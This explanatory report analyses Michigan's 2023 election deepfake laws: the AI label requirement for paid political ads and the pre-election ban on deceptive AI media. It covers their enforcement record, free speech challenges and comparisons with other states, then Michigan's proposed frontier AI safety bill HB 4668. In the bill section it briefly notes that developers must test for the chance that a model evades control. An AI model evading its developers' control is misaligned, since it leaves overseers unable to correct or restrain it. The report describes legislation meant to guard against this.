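# Michigan's election deepfake laws and its frontier AI safety bill

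## What do Michigan's 2023 election deepfake laws require?

Michigan regulates artificial intelligence in elections through four acts that took effect on 13 February 2024. One requires a label on paid political advertisements made with AI. Another makes it a crime to spread certain AI fakes of real people shortly before an election. The other two define AI and set a sentencing guideline. In 2025 Rep. Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced House Bill 4668, which would require the largest AI developers to publish safety protocols and undergo yearly audits. The bill was still in a House committee at its last recorded action, in March 2026.

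The election acts cover deepfakes, which are images, audio or video made with AI that falsely show a person saying or doing something. HB 4668 covers foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data, built for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Federal law could preempt, or displace, both the acts and the bill.

When the election acts passed in 2023, Democrats held the governor's office and narrow majorities in both legislative chambers. Republicans took control of the state House in January 2025, while Democrats kept the Senate and the governorship, so bills since then have needed support from both parties.

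The 2024 campaign influenced the timing of the election acts. Michigan was a presidential battleground with an open U.S. Senate seat, and control of the state House was at stake. According to Michigan Public, a public radio network, Secretary of State Jocelyn Benson wanted rules in place before the campaign season, and Governor Gretchen Whitmer said it had become too easy to spread falsehoods digitally. Legislative staff described a narrower worry in the House Fiscal Agency's *Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence for Political Campaigns* (2023), that an unsuspecting viewer could no longer reliably tell AI content from the real thing. The Federal Election Commission was still considering a petition for a national rule.

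### Five bills, four acts

Rep. Penelope Tsernoglou, a Democrat from East Lansing, introduced the two main bills, HB 5141 (the label requirement) and HB 5144 (the ban on deceptive media), on 12 October 2023. Rep. Matt Bierlein, a Republican, sponsored HB 5143, which defines AI for both. Two other Democrats sponsored companion bills to add the new felonies to Michigan's sentencing guidelines, HB 5142 for the label requirement and HB 5145 for the ban.

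The Department of State and the advocacy groups Public Citizen and Voters Not Politicians testified in favour of the bills. Pure Integrity for Michigan Elections registered its opposition, but the House Fiscal Agency noted that nobody testified against the bills before the House committee. The doubts raised in testimony were about which penalties to choose and how to reach only bad actors.

The bills then moved quickly. The House passed the ban by 60 to 50 on 1 November, according to MichiganVotes' *2023 House Bill 5144 / Public Act 265*. On 9 November, as lawmakers prepared to adjourn for the year, the Senate amended and passed all four bills in a session that ran from 5:05 to 5:56 pm, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Journal of the Senate* (2023). Each passed by 20 to 16 along party lines, with Democrats in favor. The House accepted the Senate's changes that evening, by 61 to 45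 on HB 5143 and HB 5144, 60 to 46 on HB 5141 and 58 to 48 on HB 5145, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Journal of the House* (2023). Five Republicans voted for the ban. Lightner, who later sponsored HB 4668, voted against all four bills, as did Rep. Joseph Aragona, a Republican who had originally co-sponsored the ban.

Sen. Ruth Johnson, a Republican and former secretary of state, said she appreciated the intent but found the process "just too rushed". She had a point, since the bills went from introduction to final vote in four weeks, and the Senate added two provisions with large effects in that last hour on the floor. One exempted utilities, and the other limited the ban to AI.

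HB 5142 did not become law. It would have made a third or later failure to label an advertisement a Class G felony under the sentencing guidelines, with up to two years in prison. The House passed it, but it never left the Senate Elections and Ethics Committee, and BillTrack50's *MI HB5142* lists it as dead at the end of 2024. It probably stalled because the Senate had removed the felony from HB 5141, which left HB 5142 with no felony to classify.

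Whitmer signed the other four on 30 November 2023. A campaign in Michigan may use any amount of AI in an advertisement if it labels the advertisement, and under these acts even a deepfake is lawful with the right label. Whitmer therefore overstated the law when she spoke of "banning deepfakes and AI in campaign advertisements" in the Michigan Governor's Office's *Governor Whitmer Signs Historic Election Bills Package* (2023).

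### The label on paid advertisements

HB 5141, now Public Act 263 of 2023, covers "qualified political advertisements". The final text, the Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 5141* (2023), defines these as paid advertisements that relate to a candidate for federal, state or local office in Michigan, an election for such an office, or a ballot question. The advertisement must also contain an image, audio or video that AI generated "in whole or substantially", so AI-written text alone does not count. The duty applies all year and whether or not the advertisement is deceptive, so an AI-drawn sunset behind a candidate's name triggers it just as a fake speech does.

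Whoever creates, originally publishes or originally distributes the advertisement must include a clear and conspicuous statement that AI generated it in whole or substantially. But a single AI image is enough for an advertisement to meet the act's definition. Read literally, the act therefore requires a campaign that uses one AI image in an ordinary web banner to overstate its use of AI.

The format depends on the medium:

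- In a graphic, the statement must be in letters at least as large as most of the other text.
- In audio, a speaker must read it clearly at the beginning or end, for at least 3 seconds.
- A video with sound needs both a spoken statement of at least 3 seconds and an on-screen one of at least 4 seconds, again in letters as large as most of the text.

The label must be in the same language as the advertisement. The act has no separate timing rule for silent video.

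A first violation is a civil infraction with a fine of up to $250, and each later one carries a fine of up to $1,000. The state need not show that the advertiser knew of the duty or meant to mislead anyone. Each offending advertisement "distributed or aired" is a separate violation, but it is unclear whether one spot shown 50 times is one violation or 50. Counting it once would cap the fine at $250, too little to matter to a serious campaign, while counting every showing would raise the cap to $49,250 ($250 plus 49 times $1,000).

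Prerecorded calls fall under a different section of the campaign finance act. An AI-generated recorded call that expressly urges people to vote for or against a candidate or ballot question must include the sentence "This message was generated in whole or substantially by artificial intelligence." A knowing violation is a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to 93 days in jail, or both. Omitting the disclaimer from a television ad carries a lighter, noncriminal penalty. A call that uses a cloned voice to give the wrong election date appears to need no disclaimer, because it doesn't urge a vote either way.

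The advertisement label requirement has broad exemptions. It does not apply to satire or parody, or to stations that are paid to air political advertisements. A broadcaster may show AI material without the label in a genuine news programme if the broadcast makes clear that the material misrepresents the person's words or conduct. A website or periodical that routinely carries general news is exempt if it gives advertisers a written policy requiring the label.

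The strangest exemption covers any business that the Michigan Public Service Commission or the Federal Communications Commission regulates, and any affiliate of such a business. It was probably meant to protect companies that merely carry other people's messages, but the wording doesn't limit it to them. An electric utility that paid for its own AI-made advertisement on a ballot question would apparently not have to label it.

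As introduced, the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 5141* (2023) was much harsher than the final act. It required the label whenever AI was used "in whole or in part." A first failure to comply could bring 93 days in jail, and a third was a felony. The draft also required a disclaimer on unpaid communications about elections and let candidates and the attorney general seek court orders against violators. The act dropped all of these provisions, but it is broader in one respect. It covers any paid advertisement, whoever pays, while the draft covered only advertisements by or for a candidate or committee.

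### What counts as AI

Both main acts use the definition of artificial intelligence in HB 5143 (Public Act 264). The House first passed a one-clause definition, which covered any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments to meet objectives that people set. The Senate expanded it, and the Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 5143* (2023) also requires that the system use machine and human inputs to perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options for information or action.

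It must do all three. That language suits a self-driving car better than a voice-cloning tool, and a defence lawyer could argue that software which only generates sound neither perceives an environment nor formulates options. The argument would probably fail because the Legislature plainly had image, audio and video generators in mind, but it would have been weaker still under the shorter House text.

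### The ban on deceptive media before an election

HB 5144 became Public Act 265 and is section 168.932f of the Michigan Compiled Laws. It concerns "materially deceptive media", which the Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 5144* (2023) defines as an image, audio or video that AI produced, that falsely depicts someone's speech or conduct, and that a reasonable viewer or listener would wrongly believe. Distributing such media, or agreeing with someone else to distribute it, is a crime only if all of the following are true:

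1. The person knows that the media falsely represents the individual in it.
2. The distribution takes place within 90 days before an election.
3. The person intends to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and the distribution is reasonably likely to do so.
4. The person intends to change how people vote by making them believe the fake is real, and the distribution is reasonably likely to have that effect.

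The person depicted need not be the candidate, so a deepfake of a police chief accusing a candidate of theft would count. The 90-day window applies before primaries and local elections as well as general elections. In both 2024 and 2026, Michigan's August primary and November general election fell 91 days apart, so the two windows together covered almost every day from early May to Election Day.

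Unlike the label requirement, the ban has no exemption for satire, news or platforms. They are protected only if an element of the crime is missing. For example, a parody that would not fool a reasonable viewer is not materially deceptive, and a newsroom that shows a deepfake to debunk it does not intend to deceive.

Labelled media is exempt, but the disclaimer must meet stricter terms than the advertisement label. It must state that the media has been manipulated by technical means and shows speech or conduct that did not occur. In a video, it must be legible on screen throughout. In an audio clip, a speaker must read it at the beginning and the end. If the maker edited an existing recording, the media must also cite the source of the original, a condition the Senate added.

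A first offence is a misdemeanor punishable by up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to $500, or both. A second offence within five years of a conviction is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 5145* (2023), which became Public Act 266, places the repeat offence in Class E of the sentencing guidelines, the same class as forging a signature on an absentee ballot. Judges need not follow the guidelines, which the Michigan Supreme Court made advisory in 2015.

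The attorney general can also seek a court order against the distributor, as can the person in the fake, a candidate it has injured or is likely to injure, and any organisation that represents the interests of voters it is likely to deceive. The judge must first check that the complaint is not frivolous. The plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher bar than in most civil suits, that the defendant knew the media was false.

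The larger obstacle is that plaintiffs may seek only a permanent injunction, which comes at the end of a case, and not a preliminary one, which a court can grant within days. A suit over a clip released in October will seldom finish before voting ends, so the civil remedy will rarely help a candidate in the current race. The limit does reduce the risk of hasty court orders silencing political speech, a real concern given the doubts about whether laws of this type are constitutional.

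HB 5144 became narrower as it moved through the legislature. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 5144* (2023), as Tsernoglou introduced it, applied to a person who "knows, or recklessly disregards whether" the media is false. That would have covered someone who forwarded a suspicious clip without caring whether it was real. The Michigan Legislature's *Substitute for House Bill No. 5144* (2023), which the House passed on 1 November, kept only "knows". Both versions covered fakes made by any technical means, but the Senate limited the bill to fakes made with AI. The House made the one notable expansion, which gave voters' organisations the right to sue. The ban's wording was unchanged in the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law*, as compiled in August 2025.

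### A cloned voice under both acts

Suppose that 60 days before a November election, a political committee pays a news website to run a 30-second video generated entirely with AI. In the video, the cloned voice of a mayoral candidate named Ellen Marsh promises to close the city's only fire station. The committee knows Marsh never said this. It wants voters to believe the video and stop supporting her, and some of them probably will.

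| Facts | Label requirement (HB 5141) | Ban (HB 5144) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid, 60 days before, no label | Breach: fine up to $250 | Breach: up to 90 days in jail, $500, or both |
| Same video with the advertisement label only | Complies | Exception not met |
| Same video with both labels | Complies | Exception met |
| Unpaid post, no label | Does not apply | Breach |
| Paid, 100 days before, no label | Breach | Does not apply, unless another election is nearer |
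| Paid, 60 days before, edited by hand without AI, no label | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The committee breaks both laws if it omits the label. The website probably breaks neither. It is exempt from the label requirement if it gave the committee a written policy, and from the ban if it did not know the voice was fake.

If the committee shows "generated in whole or substantially by artificial intelligence" on screen for 4 seconds and has a narrator read it out, it satisfies HB 5141 but does not meet the exception in HB 5144, which requires a disclaimer throughout the video that the speech never took place. A prosecutor would still have a harder case, since the short label is evidence against an intent to deceive and makes a reasonable viewer less likely to believe the clip. The model disclaimer in HB 5144 does not mention AI, so it cannot replace the advertisement label, and the safe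 course is to use both.

If the committee posts the video on its own social media page without paying anyone to promote it, the ban still applies, but the label requirement does not, because HB 5141 covers only paid advertisements.

At 100 days before a November general election, an unlabelled video risks only the civil fine, unless Marsh is also on the August primary ballot. HB 5144 counts 90 days before "an election", and 100 days before the general election is late July, just ahead of the primary, so the 90-day period would already have begun.

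Finally, suppose an editor splices real recordings of Marsh by hand, without AI, to produce the same false promise. Neither act applies, even if the clip is just as convincing and its makers just as dishonest. Marsh would have to rely on older law, such as defamation. The splice would have been a crime under the version of HB 5144 that the House first passed.

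## Would the deepfake laws survive a free speech challenge, and how do they compare with other states' laws?

No court appears to have decided whether Michigan's deepfake laws are constitutional. The ban on deceptive media would probably fail in federal court, because the appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in Michigan struck down a similar Ohio law in 2016. The label requirement is more likely to survive, though it covers more than the state can easily justify.

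### Complaints and lawsuits so far

Neither act is known to have led to a fine, a conviction or an injunction. In July, Jackson (2026) reported in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* that the law had "only been used once", when a state Senate candidate sued over a false portrayal.

That candidate was almost certainly Jason Tunney, a Saginaw lawyer who ran in a Republican special primary on 3 February 2026. AI videos showed him kissing another man, and a website claimed that a transgender group backed him. The videos had no label, according to Michigan News Source. If whoever posted them knew they were fake and meant to take votes from Tunney, posting them is the conduct the ban describes. The attorney general's office said it was not investigating, but Tunney said the State Police were. He later sued a right-wing personality for $150,000, according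 to MLive's *State Senate candidate Jason Tunney seeks $150000 in damages in deepfake lawsuit*. Private plaintiffs can get an injunction under the ban, but not damages, so his claim must rest on some other law, probably defamation.

In June 2024, Anthony Hudson, a Republican candidate for Congress, posted a TikTok video in which an AI-made voice of Martin Luther King Jr. endorsed him and said King "came back from the dead" to do so, according to Heartland Signal's *Michigan congressional candidate retracts apology for AI audio of MLK Jr* (2024). The August primary was less than 90 days away, but the ban does not seem to apply, because no reasonable listener would think King had made the recording, and it praised Hudson without attacking an opponent. The label requirement doesn't cover an ordinary TikTok post either, since it applies only to paid advertisements. Two Michigan Democrats in Congress,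 Dan Kildee and Debbie Dingell, called for federal action instead, according to Washington Examiner's *Michigan Democrats attack AI use in elections*.

The label requirement has drawn at least two complaints, although state officials told Bridge Michigan in summer 2026 that they knew of one. In June 2026 a Lansing resident accused Michigan Values PAC of using AI without a label in a television advertisement against Bridget Brink, a Democratic candidate for Congress. The PAC denied using AI, according to Bridge Michigan. Michigan Advance's *Brink attacks Maasdam after supporter files complaint over alleged AI use* (2026) reports that two detection tools found no strong sign of it. In the other complaint, Sterling Heights council member Henry Yanez accused the city of using unlabelled AI images, including one of a grand pickleball hall, to win votes for a local tax. Michigan Capitol Confidential's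 *Complaint claims Michigan city misled voters with AI images of fantasy projects* reports the city's reply that its material was public information and not political advertising.

The Brink complaint also raised the question of whether the label requirement covers federal races. The Department of State told Bridge Michigan that it does not apply the requirement to federal candidates because the campaign finance act's definition of "candidate" excludes them. It was still reviewing whether the requirement covers other groups' spending on federal races. The Gander's *Michigan to join effort to regulate deepfake political ads* (2023), however, had reported that federal campaigns would have to comply. The department's reading is also hard to reconcile with the text in FindLaw's *Michigan Compiled Laws, Chapter 169. Campaign Financing and Advertising § 169.259*, which refers to a "candidate for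 federal, state, or local office". Courts usually avoid readings that leave a word without effect. The ban doesn't raise this question because it is in a different statute, the election law, and the Michigan Legislature included federal elections in its definition of "election".

Few complaints could also mean that campaigns are complying. Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor, released three fully AI-generated advertisements in June 2026, all with disclaimers. Another advertisement that month showed him driving a tractor towards a fallen Governor Whitmer and had a fake Attorney General Dana Nessel read out both labels. Rep. Matt Bierlein, one of the laws' sponsors, told Jackson that without them such videos could have looked real and done serious damage. That is plausible but hard to test. Some damaging fakes also fall outside the laws. By early December 2025, eight months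 before the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed's primary, a Republican candidate for attorney general had posted an AI video of El-Sayed setting fire to a chair (Fox 2 Detroit, *US senate candidate El-Sayed touches on AI deepfake spreading online*).

### Why a challenge is hard to bring

The lack of enforcement makes the laws harder to attack in court. To challenge a law in federal court before being charged under it, a plaintiff must show a credible threat of enforcement, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus (2014), an early round of the Ohio case. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, considers factors such as whether officials have enforced the law before, have sent the plaintiff a warning, or allow members of the public to start a case. Michigan has almost no enforcement history, but the ban lets candidates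 and voters' organisations sue, which makes the threat more credible.

Two challenges to Minnesota's deepfake law faced this kind of difficulty. The satirist Christopher Kohls and Republican state representative Mary Franson brought the first. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend the law, because Kohls's labelled parodies fell outside it and Franson had waited too long to ask. A federal appeals panel also declined to block the law in February 2026, according to a news story reposted by the forum user RandySF (2026), *Minnesota law restricting deepfakes close to elections holds up in federal court*.

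X Corp., the social media company, brought the second lawsuit. The judge put its constitutional claims on hold while Kohls appealed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). X could still argue that the Minnesota law conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (Weld, 2025) reports that Provinzino rejected this argument in December 2025 because X had not shown that the law could harm it. FindLaw explains that users who spread fakes might face charges, but X was unlikely to. The ruling did not address the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Minnesota's law has therefore survived, but no court has found it constitutional.

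A Michigan satirist who labels every video would have the same trouble as Kohls in challenging the ban. Anyone already sued or charged under it would avoid that problem, because a defendant can raise the First Amendment as a defence.

### How Michigan compares with other states

Michigan was the fifth state to regulate AI in election communications, according to Public Citizen's *Michigan Becomes Fifth State to Regulate A.I. in Elections*. By 2026, Public Citizen counted 31 states with election deepfake laws (Pluribus News, *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test*). The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 29 with laws in effect in August 2026 (Axios, *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes*, 2026). The counts may differ because courts struck down such laws in California and Hawaii, as the Conference notes (Axios, *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law*, 2026).

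The table compares Michigan's ban with the laws of Minnesota and Texas, which are in force, and with the two that judges struck down, California's AB 2839 and Hawaii's Act 191. The time limits for AB 2839 come from JURIST's *Federal court blocks California law regulating deepfakes ahead of election* (2024). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes Act 191 at length. According to MediaPost, Minnesota's law applies for 90 days before an election or party convention, but since a 2024 amendment, the period before an election has started only when absentee voting begins.

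| State | Window | State of mind | Does a label make it lawful? | Satire | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (HB 5144) | 90 days before an election | Knows it is false; intends to harm a candidate and deceive voters | Yes | No exemption; "reasonable viewer" test | Criminal, plus permanent injunctions |
| Minnesota | 90 days before a party convention; absentee voting period before an election | Knowledge or reckless disregard, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | No | No exemption; similar "reasonable person" test | Criminal, plus injunctions |
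| Texas | 30 days before an election | Intent to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the result | No | No exemption, but intent to deceive rules out most satire | Criminal |
| California (struck down) | 120 days before an election, sometimes 60 days after | Malice, meaning knowledge or reckless disregard | Only for satire, broadcasters and candidates' fakes of themselves | Lawful only with a label | Civil damages and injunctions |
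| Hawaii (struck down) | February to November in even years | Recklessness | Yes | "Reasonable viewer" test | Criminal and civil |

Michigan requires prosecutors to prove more than the other states do, and it lets a speaker avoid liability by labelling the deepfake. Texas's law covers only video and applies for a much shorter period before an election, but a label is no defence there. Maryland's ban applies all year.

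Michigan's label requirement, HB 5141, expressly exempts satire and parody. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen told Bridge Michigan that satire is "protected no matter what". Under the ban, satire's protection depends on whether a judge or jury decides that a reasonable viewer would not have been fooled.

### The case against the ban

The First Amendment protects political speech most strongly, and speech does not lose that protection just because it is false. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals and refused to treat false statements as a general category of unprotected speech. States can still punish particular kinds of falsehood, such as defamation and fraud. A law that restricts other speech based on its content must usually pass strict scrutiny, which requires it to serve a compelling interest and restrict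 no more speech than necessary.

Michigan could argue that the ban is close enough to fraud to escape strict scrutiny, since it applies only to people who know the media is false and intend to deceive voters. California made a similar argument in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), and Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected it. He wrote that fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and suffered an injury, while California's AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely". Michigan's ban also uses the phrase "reasonably likely". Mendez also held that intent to deceive and manipulate voters was not enough by itself. When he first blocked the law in 2024, the First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that the judge seemed "very skeptical" of restrictions even on knowing falsehoods in campaigns.

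Mendez also objected that AB 2839 punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. Michigan's ban is similarly one-sided. It plainly covers a fake attack, while a fake endorsement might count if it was meant to damage a rival's chances. Mendez also faulted California's law for giving candidates and broadcasters easier terms than everyone else, but Michigan's ban avoids this problem by treating all speakers alike.

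Under strict scrutiny, a court would then ask whether the state could protect elections while restricting less speech. The Sixth Circuit faced that question in 2016 in Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus. Ohio had made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly publish a false statement about a candidate during a campaign in order to affect the result. The plaintiff, an anti-abortion group, wanted to say that Rep. Steve Driehaus had voted for taxpayer-funded abortion by supporting the Affordable Care Act. The court agreed that fair elections were a compelling interest but struck down the law because it was poorly tailored to that interest.

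Michigan's ban avoids several of the faults that the court found in Ohio's law:

- Ohio punished trivial falsehoods along with serious ones. Michigan requires a likely effect on votes and on a candidate's reputation or prospects.
- Ohio had no early check for frivolous complaints. Michigan makes judges screen civil suits and lets them award costs against a plaintiff who abuses the process.
- Ohio's law could catch companies that merely carried someone else's message, such as the owner of a billboard. Michigan's reaches them only if they share the knowledge and the intent.

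Timing is harder to defend. The Sixth Circuit objected that Ohio's process might not resolve a complaint before the election, so a false charge could hurt an honest campaign, and a ruling on a valid complaint could come too late. Michigan has no elections commission that could issue damaging preliminary findings, but without preliminary injunctions, its civil suits will also usually end after the vote. The state would be restricting speech to protect an election, but the remedy would rarely come in time to do so.

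The ban also doesn't cover much other deception, including written lies and hand-edited clips. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, told Jackson that it should not matter whether a fake comes from AI, Photoshop or an actor. The Senate limited the ban to AI, which reduced the amount of speech it restricts but made it harder to explain why the speech it still covers is a crime.

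Michigan has a good argument that its ban differs from the Ohio law in Driehaus. Ohio's law required officials to judge contestable political claims, such as whether a vote for a health bill was a vote to fund abortion. Whether a candidate spoke the words in a recording is usually a plain question of fact, which leaves less room for partisan judgment. A court could uphold the ban for that reason. But the Driehaus court did not treat knowledge of falsity as enough to save Ohio's law, and a federal trial judge in Michigan would have to follow that decision unless persuaded that the two laws differ enough.

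The label exception is the ban's other main defence. Speakers can publish any fake if they label it as fake, which Ohio never allowed. Yet Hawaii's law had an almost identically worded exception, including the duty to cite the source of edited material, and Judge Shanlyn Park struck the law down in January 2026. The satirical website The Babylon Bee had brought the case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Park found that the state could have relied on targeted fact-checking, voter education and existing law. Hawaii's expert argued that realistic fakes spread too fast for corrections to catch up. The plaintiffs' expert replied that the same was true of written misinformation.

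Park also found Hawaii's law too vague because it punished "reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate or changing votes. That finding does not apply to Michigan's laws, whose requirements of knowledge and intent are much clearer. The reasoning about alternatives applies almost completely, and Michigan's legislature built little record on the point in the four weeks it took to pass the bills. The argument that corrections come too late is most persuasive in the last days of a campaign, so Texas's 30-day window would be easier to defend than Michigan's 90-day one.

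Michigan already has another law that covers some election lies. In People v. Burkman (2024), the Michigan Supreme Court considered robocalls that falsely told Detroit voters that police and debt collectors would use information from mail ballots. The state had charged the two men behind the calls under an older statute against influencing voters by "corrupt means". The court narrowed that statute so that, for otherwise protected speech, it covers only intentional falsehoods about voting requirements or procedures that are meant to deter or influence a vote. Defenders of the deepfake ban can cite Burkman to argue that Michigan may punish some deliberate lies about elections, and that its courts will narrow a law to save it. But the narrowed statute doesn't cover otherwise protected lies about candidates, which are the ban's main target.

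The course of a challenge would depend partly on whether it began in state or federal court. The rulings in California and Hawaii aren't binding in Michigan, and a state judge hearing a prosecution wouldn't have to follow the Sixth Circuit either. Even a successful federal suit might protect only the people who brought it. Legal Insurrection's *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025) notes that Mendez's final order bars California from enforcing AB 2839 against the plaintiffs.

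In other states, complaints often concern crude mockery. Oregon's secretary of state's office opened an investigation after a complaint about a congressional candidate's advertisements, one of which showed his opponent and the governor with glowing red eyes, chasing children. News From The States' *Content creator Planet Hank sues Vermont attorney general over AI video probe* reports that Vermont's attorney general investigated a satirist who posted an unlabelled video of Rep. Becca Balint landing in a dumpster, and that the satirist sued. *Democrat AG Targeted a Content Creator for Bashing Leftist Candidate* (Charles, 2026) reports that a judge then blocked the investigation. Michigan's "reasonable viewer" test should eventually protect videos like these, but an investigation can deter a satirist long before a court applies the test.

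### The case for and against the label requirement

The label requirement is easier to defend because it doesn't forbid any message. In Citizens United v. FEC (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld disclaimer requirements for political advertisements because they inform voters and don't prevent anyone from speaking. Courts apply a milder test, called exacting scrutiny, to such requirements. The rule must be substantially related to an important government interest, and the Supreme Court added in 2021 that it must also be narrowly tailored.

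Opponents would answer that Michigan forces campaigns to say something they would rather not. The disclaimers in Citizens United told viewers who was behind an advertisement, while Michigan's disclaimer is about how the advertisement was made. A court could see that as compelled speech and apply strict scrutiny. Mendez found in 2024 that AB 2839 probably compelled speech unlawfully, but that law required labels even on parody, in letters as large as the largest text on screen. Michigan exempts parody and accepts smaller letters.

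The requirement's breadth is a more serious weakness. The state has an obvious interest in warning voters about a fake speech, but much less in warning them about an AI-drawn background, and a label that overstates a campaign's use of AI may itself mislead them. Challengers could also object that the exemptions for news outlets and utilities favour some speakers. Brennen told Jackson that research shows voters typically don't notice labels. If that is right, the requirement burdens speech for little benefit. A court could meet most of these objections by limiting the requirement to realistic depictions of people or events, though the legislature could do so more cleanly.

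A federal case in Montana may give the first useful guidance. Montana requires a disclosure on deepfakes in election communications during the 60 days before an election, and a lawsuit over digitally altered mailers challenges the law, according to Daily Montanan's *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*. Michigan would probably use the same defence as State Sen. Janet Ellis, who sponsored the Montana law. "It just requires disclosure," she said in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*. The sender's lawyers say that the mailers were not deepfakes, so the court could decide the case without settling whether a state may require the disclosure.

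## What would House Bill 4668 require of AI developers, and how does it compare with the laws of California, New York and Illinois?

HB 4668 also relies on disclosure, but from the companies that build AI models instead of the campaigns that use them. It would make the largest developers publish a safety plan, follow it, report on it every 90 days and hire an outside auditor every year. The state would not license models or set safety standards. Since Lightner introduced the bill in June 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, and Illinois's law, like HB 4668, requires audits.

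### Who would have to comply

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) applies to "large developers", which it defines by two spending tests. A company must have developed a foundation model with at least $5 million of computing power and, within the preceding 12 months, one or more foundation models with at least $100 million of computing power in total. Both amounts use the market price of cloud computing at the time, so it makes no difference whether a company rents or owns its chips.

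The bill requires both tests to be met, using the words "both of the following", but some press reports treat either one as enough. *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*, from the Lansing news service MIRS, joins the two with "or", and a Michigan Advance report by Nichols reads the same way.

The error matters for mid-sized companies. Suppose Keweenaw AI, an invented start-up, used $150 million of computing power last year to train one model. It meets both tests and would have to comply. Saginaw Systems, also invented, trained one model for $8 million and spent $30 million on all its models that year. It meets only the $5 million test, so the bill would not apply to it. If "or" were correct, Saginaw would need the same audits and reports as Keweenaw.

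In practice, the $5 million test would exclude almost no company that meets the $100 million test. A company could meet the larger test and fail the smaller one only by building at least 21 models that each cost less than $5 million. The 12-month limit matters more, because a company that trained a $300 million model and then nothing for over a year would no longer be covered, even if millions of people still used the model.

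### What counts as a critical risk

A critical risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a foundation model will kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come about through one of these kinds of incident:

- the creation and release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack that a model carries out or assists
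- conduct by a model, with limited human intervention, that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it, meaning one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence

When a person uses a model to cause the harm, the harm counts only if the developer's activities made it substantially easier or more likely.

The bill sets the damage figure at $1 billion, but several accounts get it wrong. The summary that legislators received, the House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), gives $1 million, while Nichols and *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and 'critical harm' measures in Lansing* (2025) give $100 million. At $1 million, an ordinary data theft could qualify, which would make the bill look far more intrusive than it is.

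### What developers would have to do

The central document is the safety and security protocol. A developer would have to publish it prominently on its website and then follow it. Among other things, the protocol must describe in detail:

- how the developer tests for critical risks, allowing for the chance that a model evades control or that someone misuses it, modifies it or uses it to build another model
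- what level of risk the developer considers intolerable, and what it will do if a model exceeds that level
- how it decides whether to deploy a model that poses critical risks
- how it protects its models from unauthorised access by insiders and outsiders
- what safeguards it uses, how it judges their effectiveness, and how it will respond to an imminent critical risk
- when it will report incidents, and to whom

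The developer must publish any material change to the protocol within 30 days.

At least once every 90 days, the developer must also publish a transparency report with the conclusions of its recent risk assessments. Each report covers the period from 120 to 30 days before publication, so the public would learn of an assessment one to four months late. If the developer has deployed a model riskier than its earlier ones, it must explain why and what safeguards it applied. It must also assess its most dangerous model for each type of critical risk, "whether deployed or not", and update the published assessment when it changes. Outsiders would learn more from this duty than from most others in the bill, because a company's most capable model is often unreleased.

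Developers would have to keep records of their safety tests for five years, in enough detail for a qualified outsider to repeat them. They could redact published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. But they would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the unredacted version for at least five years and let the attorney general inspect it.

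Once a year, a "reputable third-party auditor" would examine whether the developer had followed its own protocol and whether any passage was too unclear to check. The auditor would also report suspected false statements and improper redactions. The audit team would need expertise in both corporate compliance and AI safety, and the developer would have to publish the report within 90 days of completion.

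The whistleblower rules protect employees, including corporate officers and some contractors and unpaid advisers, who report a critical risk to a state or federal authority. An employee who suffers retaliation has 90 days to sue and can seek damages and reinstatement. An employee who had not yet made a report must prove by clear and convincing evidence that they were about to. The developer also faces a civil fine of up to $500. These terms match Michigan's general whistleblower law of 1980, and the drafters probably copied them from it. The bill also requires developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and to give monthly updates to any employee who raises one.

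The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation of the publication and audit rules, as well as a court order to comply. Since a covered company has used at least $100 million of computing power in a year, the fine for one violation would be at most 1% of that amount. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a developer's activities if they present an imminent critical risk, even if the developer had broken none of the bill's other rules.

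### What the bill leaves to developers

Developers would set their own thresholds for intolerable risk. The protocol must include "any justification" for these thresholds, which seems to allow a developer to offer none. The yearly auditor would check whether a company followed its protocol, not whether the protocol was adequate, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise little. The auditor would flag vague passages, and the attorney general could argue that a vague protocol violates the requirement to describe its contents "in detail", but no official would approve the protocol in advance.

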